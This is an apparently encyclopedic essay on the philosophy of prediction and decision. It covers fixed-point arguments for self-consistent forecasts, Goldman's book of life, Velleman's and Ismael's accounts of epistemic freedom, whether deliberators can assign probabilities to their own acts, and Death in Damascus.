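Most possible responses to an announced prediction give an equation that has a solution, although some philosophers expect such equations to have none in general. With n options there are nⁿ possible responses, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no solution. The share without a solution is a quarter for two options, eight in twenty-seven for three, and never more than about 37 per cent. But this count gives every response equal weight, so it cannot show how common contrary people are.

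### Forecasts of a share

An election forecaster usually announces a share of the vote, which changes the mathematics. In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. Two papers from 1954 reached more hopeful conclusions, Herbert Simon's about election polls and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* about market prices. Both used L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let f(p) be the result when the forecast p is announced. Suppose that f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result, and that both lie in a bounded range such as 0 to 1. Then p = f(p) has at least one solution, which is a forecast that stays true when announced.

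The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Every share lies between 0 and 1, so f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. A continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero, so f(p) = p for some p, and that forecast is correct.

Polls can push voters either way. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a "bandwagon effect", in which voters move towards the leading party, and an "underdog effect", in which they move towards a trailing one. In a hypothetical referendum with an underdog effect, the share voting yes could be f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is the yes share forecast by a published poll. Raising the forecast by ten percentage points then lowers the yes vote by five.

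If nobody publishes a forecast, 64 per cent will vote yes. If a pollster discovers this and publishes it, the share falls to 48 per cent and the yes side loses. If he corrects the forecast to 48 before publishing, the result will be 56, and further corrections give 52, 54 and 53. When he publishes a forecast p, the share voting yes is 0.8 − 0.5p, so he can skip the corrections by solving p = 0.8 − 0.5p. The solution is about 0.533, so if he announces 53.3 per cent, that share will vote yes.

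The corrections converge on the answer because each error is half the previous one. With f(p) = 1 − p, a pollster who started at 60 percent would alternate between 60 and 40 forever, although a forecast of 50 would have been correct.

The pollster also has to know f, which includes knowing how far people will believe him (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). If only half the voters believe the forecast and the other half vote as they would have anyway, the result is 0.72 − 0.25p and the correct forecast rises to 57.6 per cent. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can find. In more realistic models, even of otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data (Jordan, 1980, *On the predictability of economic events*).

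### Responses that jump

Suppose instead that 40 per cent of voters vote yes if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, and 60 per cent do if it is lower. Every forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high, and every lower one is too low, so no forecast is correct.

This can happen with any single deterministic agent who faces a yes-or-no choice. She either votes yes or doesn't, whatever probability of a yes she hears announced, so f(p) is always 0 or 1. A function with only those two values is continuous only if it is constant. The theorem therefore guarantees a correct announcement only for an agent who would do the same whatever she heard, and in that case it is obvious without the theorem that a correct announcement exists.

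Electorates are easier to forecast than a single voter because voters change their minds at different forecast levels. An electorate's response still jumps, since votes come in whole numbers, and Simon's use of continuous quantities is open to objection for that reason. But if a hundred thousand voters switch one at a time as the forecast rises, each jump is a single vote, and some forecast will be within one vote of the result. An error of one vote is small in an electorate of that size, but it is the whole result when there is only one voter.

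Chance can restore a solution. Take a contrary voter who votes no if the announced probability of a yes is above one half, and yes if it is below. If she tossed a fair coin on hearing exactly one half, that announcement would be correct. (Reflective oracles, a construction for programs that reason about themselves, rely on randomness in a similar way.)

The forecaster can randomise instead. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make his errors average out, even if the response to his forecasts is unknown and discontinuous. The forecaster publishes forecasts over many rounds and uses a learning algorithm to adjust them to the results. His final rule picks at random among the forecasting rules he used in those rounds. After n rounds, the average error is roughly proportional to 1/√n. He can also make the errors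 average out within chosen groups of people, or on any finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

In the referendum that jumps between 40 and 60, he would announce a figure just under 50 about half the time and a figure just over 50 the other half. Each forecast would miss by about ten points, but the misses would go in opposite directions and cancel out on average. Perdomo's conclusion that one can always predict social events accurately is true here only of the average, not of each forecast.

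### The book of life

In his 1968 paper "Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life", the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines reading a complete prediction of his own life, in a scene reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). He finds an old library book with his name as its title. It describes his childhood correctly, and the entry for the present moment, 3:03, describes him reading the book. He turns to the entry for 3:21 and finds "He is reading this sentence."

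To refute the book, he only has to stay away from that sentence when the time comes. He closes the book, then reopens it at an earlier passage, which seems safe, and loses himself in memories. When he next notices the time, it is 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he must have refuted the book. He turns the pages to check, catches sight of the sentence, and sees that the entry is for 3:21.

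Goldman concludes that a determined world could contain true predictions of people's acts and still look much like ours, and that our world may therefore be determined too.

The prediction comes true because he misremembers a time and then opens the book at the wrong page. Critics reply that such a book would need similar lucky coincidences wherever its subject read ahead. His reaction to each entry he read in advance would have to make that entry true, and the laws of nature don't ensure that it will. In the table, three of the four responses allow an entry to be written so that it comes true. Suppose, for illustration, that the same were true of three entries in four, and that the entries were independent. The chance that twenty entries could all be written this way would be about three in a thousand.

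In an example from the textbook *Free Will* (Broadview Press, 2011), a scientist writes a book that predicts which socks Fred Schmidlap will wear. Fred reads the prediction and perversely puts on the other pair. He would do this whichever pair the scientist wrote down, so the book cannot be correct, even by luck, as long as Fred can read it in advance.

The reply about coincidences does not refute Goldman, because he needed only one possible world containing such a book. But the book adds little to his case. Fred's world could be just as deterministic as Goldman's and still contain no true account of Fred's future that he could read beforehand. Whether such an account is possible depends on how its reader would react, and determinism is compatible with both Fred's reaction and Goldman's.

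### Fink's objection to Popper and MacKay

Fink objects that a forecaster might find a prediction that already includes the effect of announcing it. His objection rests on classical mechanics, where a measurement disturbs a system only by interacting with it under the usual laws, so a forecaster could calculate the disturbance exactly. Fink calls his view a "fallible" intuition and offers no proof.

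The theorem of 1954 implies that a self-consistent prediction would exist if announcements could vary smoothly and the brain responded smoothly to them. But a choice between two definite acts involves a jump, so the theorem does not guarantee a self-consistent prediction of it. If the contrary box had a dial instead of a switch, and dimmers on both lamps, it would have a self-consistent prediction, in which both lamps glow at half strength. The original box, which has to light one lamp or the other, has none. So Popper and MacKay cannot rule out self-consistent predictions in general, and Fink cannot assume that there is one for a particular chooser.

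Even where a self-consistent prediction exists, MacKay can reply, as he did about the corrected slip, that the woman would not be wrong to disbelieve it. Fink's objection is stronger against MacKay's claim that she lacks no knowledge, because such a prediction is a truth about her choice that someone could tell her without making it false.

### Several correct predictions

Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. Suppose a trusted analyst announces that a share p of depositors will withdraw their money, and the share who then do so is 3p² − 2p³. This equals p when p is 0, one half or 1, so the analyst will be right if he announces that none, half or all of the depositors will withdraw.

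To know whether the bank will survive, someone must know both exactly how depositors respond to each announcement and which announcement the analyst will make. In a deterministic world, the earlier state and the laws also fix which one he makes, and a predictor outside the world could work it out. The analyst cannot work it out from f, which gives only the result of each possible announcement. If he only wants to be right, he has no reason to prefer one extreme to the other. He needs another aim, such as keeping the bank open, and his forecast is then a decision about what happens to the bank. Palacio-Vera similarly finds that, among trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction may be possible even when a correct private one is not.

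One way to narrow the choice is to test whether each solution is stable after a small error. If the analyst announces 51 per cent instead of 50, about 51.5 per cent withdraw, and if he keeps publishing the latest figure, the run grows until nearly everyone has withdrawn. The middle solution is therefore unstable, but the other two are stable, so this test does not rule out either one.

Accuracy alone does not always determine which forecast to announce. Imagine an agent who says yes with whatever probability she hears announced. A forecast of 50 per cent is correct, but it predicts her answer no better than a coin toss. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every test of this sort of correctness and still explain none of the variation in what people do. A forecast of 0 or 100 per cent would be exactly right every time, so a forecaster who wants to be as accurate as possible should avoid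 50, but accuracy gives him no reason to prefer 0 to 100 or 100 to 0.

If the woman at breakfast is a conformist, who eats whatever she hears she will eat, the writer of the slip is in the analyst's position. He chooses her breakfast, even if he thinks he is only predicting it.

### A single correct prediction

In the referendum, the equation's solution, 53.3 per cent, is the only forecast that would be correct if announced. The vote comes out at 53.3 per cent only if somebody announces that figure. If the pollster announces 70 per cent, 45 per cent vote yes, and if he says nothing, 64 per cent do.

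For a yes-or-no act, a single solution means that the agent would do the same thing whichever prediction she heard, as in the first two rows of the table. Suppose the woman's doctor has advised her to eat prunes, and she would do so whether the slip read "prunes" or "porridge". The "prunes" slip is correct because the doctor's advice convinces her to eat them.

She could try to decide by the slip alone and stop thinking about the advice. But then she would eat whichever dish was written on it, porridge or prunes, and either prediction would be correct. "Prunes" is the only correct prediction as long as she does not use the slip to decide. Knowing that the writer is always right would not help her, because if she followed whatever he wrote, he would be right whichever dish he named.

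This reasoning assumes that her response stays the same because her reasons do. A nervous pianist might fumble a hard passage after hearing any prediction about it, although she would have played it well if she had heard none. "You will fumble it" is then the only correct announcement, and once she has heard it, she may as well take the fumble as given, just as the voter takes the rain as given. Her nerves cause the fumble, and they would have caused it even if someone had told her that she would play the passage perfectly.

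## Decisions as beliefs that make themselves true

A woman choosing between porridge and prunes may wonder which she will eat, even if nobody hands her a slip. Unlike an observer, she can answer the question by making up her mind. In 1958 Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that a person can be certain of her own future act either from evidence, as an observer would be, or because she has decided on it, but not in both ways at once. If she is certain from evidence alone, she is treating the act as something that will happen to her, and while she is still deciding she is not certain.

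### Knowing a decision before making it

Carl Ginet made the stricter claim in 1962 that nobody can know her own decision before she makes it, because to decide is to pass from not knowing what one will do to knowing it. He went on to argue that decisions have no causes, because if they had, a person could in principle learn the causes and work out her decision in advance. This last step fails, because the output of the contrary box has causes even though nobody can correctly announce it to the box. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, suggests that Hampshire and Hart, and David Pears, who also wrote about predicting and deciding, perhaps came closest to combining this sort of ignorance with the view that a decision is a belief.

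Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that a person can be certain of what she will do and still have a decision to make, because answering the question whether she will do something doesn't answer the question whether to do it. A player may expect to lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose because she has a reason to throw it. She believes she will lose in both cases, but she bases the expectation on evidence and the decision on reasons for acting.

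People are often certain that they will take a job or marry their partner, and Hieronymi thinks they can still decide to do so. A follower of Ginet can reply that they are certain because they have already decided. Someone who predicts her own choice by going over the reasons for it may also make that choice in the process. Hieronymi grants this last point and looks for cases in which the certainty comes from something else.

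In one example, a woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend tells her she will, and she believes it because the friend knows her well. But she does not yet find the reasons for adopting as strong as her friend expects her to, so she has not decided. On Ginet's view, she would have to lose this belief before she could decide. Hieronymi thinks it more natural that her trust in her friend would grow as she came to see the reasons.

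In a stranger case, a man pays neuroscientists to make him decide, every morning at 7:30, to go for a walk. One morning he looks at the cold weather and his warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch. He is still confident that the scientists will somehow change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he may as well go, and he goes.

A critic could say that the woman does not know what she will decide, because friends make mistakes. This objection does not apply to the man, because the scientists never fail. The critic could then doubt whether a decision the scientists produced is the man's own, but that is a doubt about his freedom, and Ginet's claim covered every decision, free or not.

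Hieronymi thinks deliberation loses its point when the outcome does not depend on it. Someone with a genetic condition might have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness, whatever he decides. He is uncertain what will happen, but he can only decide how to plan around it. The woman is certain that she will adopt, but whether she does depends on her decision.

### Epistemic freedom

Velleman (1989) begins *Epistemic freedom* with a different feature of decisions: the person deciding seems unable to get the answer wrong. He defines epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible statements without risk of being wrong.

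Fernandes explains how this could happen with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. Velleman holds that agents also have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, and that this desire moves them to act as they expect to act. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will go to bed, the extra motivation may be enough to make her go, and the same holds for staying up. She knows that either belief would turn out true, so she can adopt either without risk of being wrong. For Velleman, her decision is such a belief, provided she is aware that it makes itself true.

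Tamsin does what she believes she will do, just as the conformist does what is announced, so either belief would be correct. She need not conform to other people's predictions, and may enjoy defying them. The contrary box passes MacKay's test because it would never be wrong to reject a prediction it is shown, but it has no epistemic freedom because any prediction it affirmed would be false.

Velleman uses epistemic freedom to explain why people feel free. In a passage that Holton quotes in *Free Will XV*, he distinguishes two ways in which the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow more than one outcome. It is epistemically open if a correct description of the present, together with those laws, allows more than one correct description of the future. Tamsin's evening can be epistemically open even if the world is deterministic.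 Velleman argues that people notice epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness. He suggests treating claims about moral responsibility like claims about colour, as something people project onto what they see.

This differs from the older explanation that people feel free because they are ignorant. In Spinoza's version, which Syrakos quotes, people are conscious of their actions but do not know the causes that determine them. Velleman thinks people would still feel free even if they had complete knowledge. Fernandes reports an example Velleman adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a doctor knows where a nurse is going to take a patient. The doctor could still correctly predict a different destination, because the nurse would take the patient wherever he said.

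In a deterministic world, though, complete evidence would also show which destination the doctor was going to name. He would be right if he named another, but he won't. Velleman can accept this because he does not claim that the doctor is free from causes.

On Velleman's view, Coghill cannot decide to leave the beans off his breakfast, because he dislikes them too much. If he came to believe that he would have them, his wish to act as he expects would hardly overcome that dislike. The belief would be false, so he has no epistemic freedom in the matter. Fernandes points out that the account likewise rules out deciding on any action that a person is highly motivated to perform. Velleman accepts this, but it is a serious drawback, because people usually think they decide most clearly when they know what they want.

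### A question with no wrong answer

Ismael argues for a similar freedom without assuming a desire for self-knowledge. A machine cannot correctly answer whether its next word will be "no". She reverses this case by imagining an oracle that is asked, "What is about to be shown in your output channel?" Whatever the oracle answers, such as "tea" or "coffee", appears in that channel and is therefore correct. The oracle cannot answer falsely, so no fact about the world restricts what it may answer.

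Now suppose a kitchen sends up whichever drink appears on the screen. The oracle can name the drink it prefers, and its answer will still be correct. Ismael remarks that preferences guide the answer once the facts no longer constrain it.

She thinks people are in this position when they ask themselves what they will decide. They do not always do what they decide to do, but their answer to this question is always true because they give it by deciding. An observer may find it hard to guess whether the woman will decide on porridge, but the woman herself cannot get it wrong. She also cannot wait to find out, because there is no decision to observe until she makes it.

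Velleman's self-fulfilling belief is about an act and causes it. Ismael and the philosopher James Joyce hold instead that the belief is about a decision and is itself that decision. Fernandes reports that they compare this to promising, where saying "I hereby promise" is making the promise, rather than predicting or causing one.

Ismael uses "interference" for the way a system's predictions affect the world it is trying to predict. In her *Author Response to Commentaries* (August 2025), she distinguishes interference from ignorance and from disturbance, and calls self-reference its purest form. The oracle's case is one of interference because its answer is part of what the question is about, not because it lacks information about its screen or because someone has disturbed a measurement.

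But a faulty screen that always showed "tea" would also answer Ismael's question correctly every time, and it would decide nothing. In *The practical arrow*, Price distinguishes agents from observers, including observers who refer to themselves, more sharply than Ismael does. He uses this distinction to argue that her explanation of why people can affect the future but not the past is incomplete, because it must also appeal to the direction in time that agents face. The faulty screen is a reason to want such a distinction here too. The oracle resembles an agent because it selects its answer for the sake of the drink.

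### Being sick and going for a walk

Anscombe asked in *Intention* how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". Both describe the speaker's future in nearly the same grammar. Ismael answers that an intention affirms itself and also makes what it predicts more likely. A prediction of sickness normally does neither. The speaker infers it from her nausea and may be wrong, and she would be just as likely to be sick if she hadn't made it.

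Ismael admits that the example is imperfect, because the thought of being sick can bring on the feeling, and she suggests "I'm going to get old" as a better contrast. But changing the example does not solve the problem. A pianist's fear that she will fumble may help to make her fumble, yet the fear is not an intention, so a thought needs to do more than make an outcome likelier to count as one. Ismael can reply that the fear does not affirm itself, since the pianist may still play well. But "I'm going to go for a walk" may also turn out false, if the speaker breaks her ankle on the stairs. Only the decision behind the sentence is safe from error. Ismael's contrast therefore depends on taking the sentence about the walk to express a decision, which is the difference that Anscombe wanted explained.

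Hieronymi's distinction separates the two speakers by the kind of reason each would give. If someone asks the first speaker why she is going to be sick, she will mention the oysters, which are evidence that she will be. The second speaker will say that she wants some fresh air, which is a reason to take the walk but is not by itself evidence that she will take it. The test also works when the words are identical, as when two players both say that they are going to lose but only one intends to.

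### A resolution kept 60 per cent of the time

Suppose a woman decides each evening whether to exercise the next morning. Her diary shows that she exercises on 60 per cent of mornings after deciding to, and on 5 per cent after deciding not to. When she decides to exercise, she cannot be wrong that she has decided to, but a prediction that she will exercise is still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

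Before she decides, she can draw two forecasts from the diary: a 60 per cent chance of exercising if she decides to, and a 5 per cent chance if she decides not to. Her decision settles which forecast she should use, and the gap of 55 percentage points measures how much difference it makes. Whether she could also have given her decision a probability beforehand is a separate dispute.

Ismael says that decisions "feed into prediction, without being constrained by it". The woman would be foolish to promise a friend a lift to the gym as if her decision guaranteed she would go. But she cannot look up her decision in the diary, because it shows only what usually follows each decision.

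Ismael's and Velleman's accounts differ on the extent of Tamsin's freedom. On Ismael's, she has complete freedom over her decision, but her freedom over the act is only as strong as the link between the decision and the act. Velleman's account concerns acts directly, so it requires her to know that she would do what she believed she would do. She may know this about raising her hand, but her diary shows that she does not know it about tomorrow's exercise. If someone has glued her to her armchair without her noticing, she can still decide to go to bed, and on Ismael's account she is right about what she has decided, but her belief that she will go to bed is false on either account.

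A forecast can also be a reason for deciding one way rather than another. In Ismael's example, someone would prefer to exercise five days a week but knows that she is more likely to keep to three. Suppose she would keep to a five-day plan in 60 per cent of weeks and a three-day plan in 90 per cent, and would do no exercise in the other weeks. She would average 3 sessions a week on the five-day plan and 2.7 on the three-day plan. But if her physiotherapist wants her to have as many weeks as possible with at least three sessions, the three-day plan is better.

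A forecast used this way can become an excuse. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a man on a strict diet expects to give it up before it does much good, and so sees little point in refusing today's pizza. White objects that people should not use their expected weakness to get benefits they would have to forgo if they were stronger. In Hieronymi's version of the condition, a person who plans around her weakness should still be guided by the reasons she would want to act on if she could rely on herself. The woman who chooses three days for the sake of her health meets this condition, but she would not if she stayed in bed today because she was bound to miss some mornings anyway.

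Hieronymi also thinks something is wrong when a person needs to plan like this. When things go well, a person who thinks it best to do something tomorrow can count on herself to decide to do it then. If she has to arrange penalties or lower her aims, she is treating her later decision almost as someone else's. The fault is ordinary weakness of will, and in Hieronymi's view it does not arise just because she has predicted her own conduct.

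### Wishful belief

If people may believe whatever will come true once they believe it, a kind of wishful thinking seems permissible. Fernandes presses this objection, following H. P. Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya. In her version of one of Langton's cases, a boy called Carlo wonders what Santa will bring him. In previous years he has got whatever he believed he would get, within reason, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he comes to believe he will get a toy bear, his belief will be true, and he will then have good evidence for it. But he does not have that evidence yet, so it would be wishful to pick the bear and believe he will get it, even after he found out what his mother was doing.

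Carlo can affirm any of several gifts without being wrong, so he has epistemic freedom as Velleman defines it, but it does not follow that he is justified in forming any of these beliefs. Velleman needs that justification too, since he claims that people feel free to decide either way because they have a licence to believe either thing. Fernandes adds that the licence extends even to beliefs that contradict everything the agent knows about her own motives.

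Another of her examples suggests that safety from error cannot explain the feeling of freedom by itself. Raamy is so stubborn that he does whatever he believes he will do. If he believed he would swim in a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is too frightened even to imagine swimming there, and he knows he could never form the belief. The belief would be true if he formed it, yet he does not feel free to swim. Fernandes concludes that the theory works only for agents to whom it already seems that they can believe either thing at will. That apparent ability needs explaining as much as the feeling of freedom does.

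She prefers to explain the feeling partly by ignorance. On this view, Tamsin feels free because her beliefs leave open whether she will go to bed, and no special permission to believe is necessary. But it also implies that Tamsin could not sensibly deliberate once a reliable informant had convinced her that she would go to bed. Hieronymi's cases count against this, since the woman who trusts her friend's prediction can go on thinking about whether to adopt without seeming confused. So deliberation does not require ignorance, though ignorance may explain why many choices feel open.

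### Whether a decision is a belief

Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will decide to go to bed, and she believes it. If a decision is just a belief about what one decides, she seems to have made her decision by taking her partner's word. Joyce and Ismael could require that a belief come from desire, not evidence, to count as a decision. Fernandes replies that the belief Tamsin takes from her partner would also make itself true, which is the feature that was supposed to explain her freedom. A belief's origin in desire adds nothing to its justification, so the explanation would no longer rest on justification.

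The identification also fails in the other direction, because a person can believe he will do something without having decided to do it. In another of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists tell a volunteer that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. His belief alone will not make him walk. To walk intentionally, he must still decide to, and he will decide because of something he sees in favour of walking, perhaps only that he wants to get it over with.

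Holton asks his students whether Velleman's claim could survive without his theory of intentions. Part of Ismael's claim can survive without that theory. Deciding may be an act, as promising is, and the belief about what one has decided may come with it or just after it. The act would still settle what the person has decided, and she would not need evidence about her decision to make it. Ismael explains why people feel free by combining this ability to settle what one decides with the ability to defy predictions, and neither requires a decision to be a belief. For example, the woman who reads "porridge" on her slip can decide on prunes and eat them even if her decision is not a belief.

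## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options

The woman with the exercise diary could also count how often she decides to exercise. If she has decided to on seven evenings in ten, she might think, before deciding tonight, that there is a 70 per cent chance she will decide to exercise. Anyone who had read the diary could make the same prediction. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that she herself should not assign a probability to her decision while she is making it, a view Levi sums up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

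Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes weak and strong versions of this thesis. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing among options gives none of them a probability of one or zero. Ginet's claim that nobody can know her decision before she makes it is an example. On the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, she gives her options no probabilities at all. The strong version applies only to the options she is choosing among now, so Levi allows her to forecast what she will decide next week. She may also have conditional probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance that she will exercise if she decides to.

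But the ban spreads to other events. Alan Hájek, a critic of the thesis, imagines deliberating between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a probability for going to Iraq, he may not have one for his wife's worrying either. The same holds for any event E that is more likely, or less likely, if the agent does A. The rules of probability give

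P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)],

so anyone who had a probability for E, as well as the two conditional probabilities, could work out a probability for A.

### A ticket that changes the choice

The best-known argument for the strong thesis depends on measuring belief by betting. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a person's degree of belief is, roughly, the extent to which she is prepared to act on it. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains tomorrow, and 90 is both the most she would pay for it and the least she would sell it for. Her betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, which on this view is also the probability she assigns to rain. The rate should be the same for any prize, as long as the sums are modest.

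Suppose the agent can do A, which is worth 10 to her, or B, which is worth 10.2, on a scale that includes money and everything else she cares about. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if she does A.

| | If she does A | If she does B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ticket | 10 | 10.2 |
| With the ticket | 10 − 0.7 + 1 = 10.3 | 10.2 − 0.7 = 9.5 |

She would do B without the offer, but once it is made, her best plan is to buy the ticket and do A, as long as the ticket costs less than 0.8. That limit shows only that the prize is big enough to change her mind, not that she thinks A is 80 per cent likely.

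The rate also varies with the prize. She would pay up to 1.8 for a ticket on A that pays 2, and up to 9.8 for one that pays 10, which are rates of 90 and 98 per cent. She will buy whenever the prize exceeds the price by more than 0.2, the amount by which B is better than A. Spohn pointed out in 1977 that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain and not on the odds. For a ticket on B with a prize of 1, she would pay anything up to 1, because she can do B and collect. At that prize, her rates for A and B would be 80 and 100 per cent, but the probabilities of two options that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

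One reply is to make the stakes very small. A prize of 0.1 cannot make up for the difference of 0.2, so the offer no longer affects what she does. She would pay nothing for a ticket on A and up to 0.1 for a ticket on B, which gives rates of zero and one. These at least add up correctly. (If A and B were worth exactly the same, even a tiny prize would tip the choice, and the reply would fail.)

Levi's own argument starts from betting rates like these. He reasons that an agent who knows she prefers option B, and can carry it out, should pay the full value of the prize for a bet that she will choose B. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do B. By the weak thesis, something she is certain not to do is not an option for her, so B is her only option. Every decision would then have only one option, and the principle that one should choose the best available option would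 never rule anything out. Levi wants the principle to be able to rule things out, so he denies that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own options.

### Beliefs that need not show in bets

Rabinowicz objects that the agent should pay the full price for the ticket only if she has no doubt that she will do B after buying it. Someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

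Levi (2007) answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this doubt cannot arise in his example. If buying the ticket and doing B is one of her options, she must be certain that she will do both if she chooses that option. If she has to consider the ticket on its own, she is not deliberating about B, and Levi has no objection to her predicting whether she will do B.

Rabinowicz accepts that if probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options, but he thinks this is a reason to stop equating the two. Joyce had made a similar reply to Levi in 2002, saying that the betting argument does not show that such probabilities are incoherent, "only that they are difficult to measure". Similarly, a large thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of water, but nobody infers that the water had no temperature before.

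Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not disturb the choice. The agent agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 1 if she does A, before she learns whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose she thinks A is 30 per cent likely. At a price of 0.4, she expects to lose 0.1 if she has to buy. At 0.2, she expects to lose 0.1 if she has to sell. The only price at which she expects no loss either way is 0.3, so a cautious person, who judges the agreement by the worse of the two cases, would accept only that price. Since she does not know which side of the bet she will be on, the agreement gives her no reason to do A or to avoid it.

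He admits that philosophers dispute this rule of caution, and under Levi's own rule she should refuse. People are also rarely so completely ignorant of what someone will ask of them. The scheme is therefore hardly a practical way to measure anyone's beliefs, but it counts against the claim that a probability for one's own option could have no connection with betting.

In his 2007 paper, Levi concedes that an agent could have probabilities for her options without incoherence, but says they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", because she could not use them to calculate what any option is worth. Spohn likewise argued that people choose the act they like most, regardless of how probable it is. The remaining question is what use such probabilities have.

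Joyce partly agrees with them. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it." He uses the probabilities to explain how a decision comes about. On his account, a person becomes more confident that she will decide on A as A comes to look better to her, and when she is certain, she has decided.

### The question about toast

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce thinks, as Velleman does, that an intention involves a belief that makes itself true, so he counts a half-formed intention as a partial belief. Levi has no reason to deny that people have such intentions, but he denies that a deliberating agent can base a probability for her act on the usual sort of evidence, such as a diary. Joyce says something close to this when he claims that a deliberating agent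 may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply to Hájek, who thinks that gaps in a person's probabilities cause trouble throughout probability theory. On the strong thesis, a person's probabilities for her options vanish when she starts deliberating and return when she stops, without new evidence to explain either change. Liu and Price compare this with a more familiar gap that nobody finds mysterious. A detective was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she found new evidence at lunch, and she has been thinking it over since. It would be misleading to say at three o'clock that she is 75 per cent sure, because she is between opinions.

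Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers can assign probabilities to a deliberating agent's act when the agent cannot, although she has better evidence than they do. Liu and Price answer with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do while you are making up your mind, you think about the reasons for doing it. In their example, a guesthouse owner asks at breakfast whether you will have toast, and also whether you expect to order toast today. While you are deciding, the second question only repeats the first. A question about tomorrow's order would have been an ordinary request for a forecast.

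But suppose the owner needs to know whether to slice more bread, and you have not decided yet. You could sensibly answer, "I have toast four mornings in five, so you had better." This gives her a forecast based on good evidence without ordering toast, so the second question did have its own answer.

If you give a probability for your own choice while deliberating, Liu and Price could say that you stopped deliberating for a moment to do so. They allow that a person might carry a phone that forecasts his choices as he makes them, but they deny that the phone is part of the agent, since it takes no responsibility for what he decides. A person's memory of his past breakfasts, from which he might predict the next one, is harder to treat as a separate device. Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz reports, points out that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we find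 that we already had an opinion. Nobody would say that the opinion formed only when the question was asked, "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

If Sobel is right, deliberation draws an agent's attention away from her forecast, but she still has the forecast. Liu and Price would have little objection to this, because they allow an agent to keep a record of her earlier probabilities and think that whether to keep calling them probabilities is partly a matter of terminology. Their diagnosis brings Joyce's and Levi's positions closer together. It is less successful against Hájek, who argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that such probabilities have many possible uses in a theory of decision. Whether an agent may use her forecast is a substantive question, because in some cases the answer changes what she should do.

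### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory a story in which Death has an appointment with someone and waits in the city where he has predicted that person will be. Suppose a woman can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts correctly nine times in ten, whichever city people choose. He has already gone to one of the cities, and she can't change which. Let survival be worth 1 to her and death 0.

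Causal decision theory tells her to judge each act by what it would bring about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the outcome depends on what she does, and u(A, K) is how good A would be if K were true. Here there are two hypotheses, that Death is in Aleppo and that he is in Damascus. Let q be her probability that she will go to Aleppo. Then

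- P(Death is in Aleppo) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q
- U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8q
- U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If she leans towards Aleppo, so that q is 0.8, Death is probably there. Aleppo is then worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, so she should stay in Damascus. But as she comes round to staying, q falls, and when it reaches 0.2 the values are reversed and she should flee to Aleppo. Decision theorists call this decision dependence, which Fusco (2023) connects with Gibbard and Harper and with Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation. Every forecast except q = 0.5, which makes each city worth 0.5, makes the less likely choice the better one.

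Whether she ever reaches that forecast depends on how sharply she reacts. Suppose that at each step she adds half of Aleppo's advantage over Damascus to q, so that q falls when the advantage is negative. Starting from 0.8, q moves to 0.56, 0.512 and 0.502, and soon settles at even odds. If she instead adds one and a quarter times the advantage, q alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as she keeps thinking.

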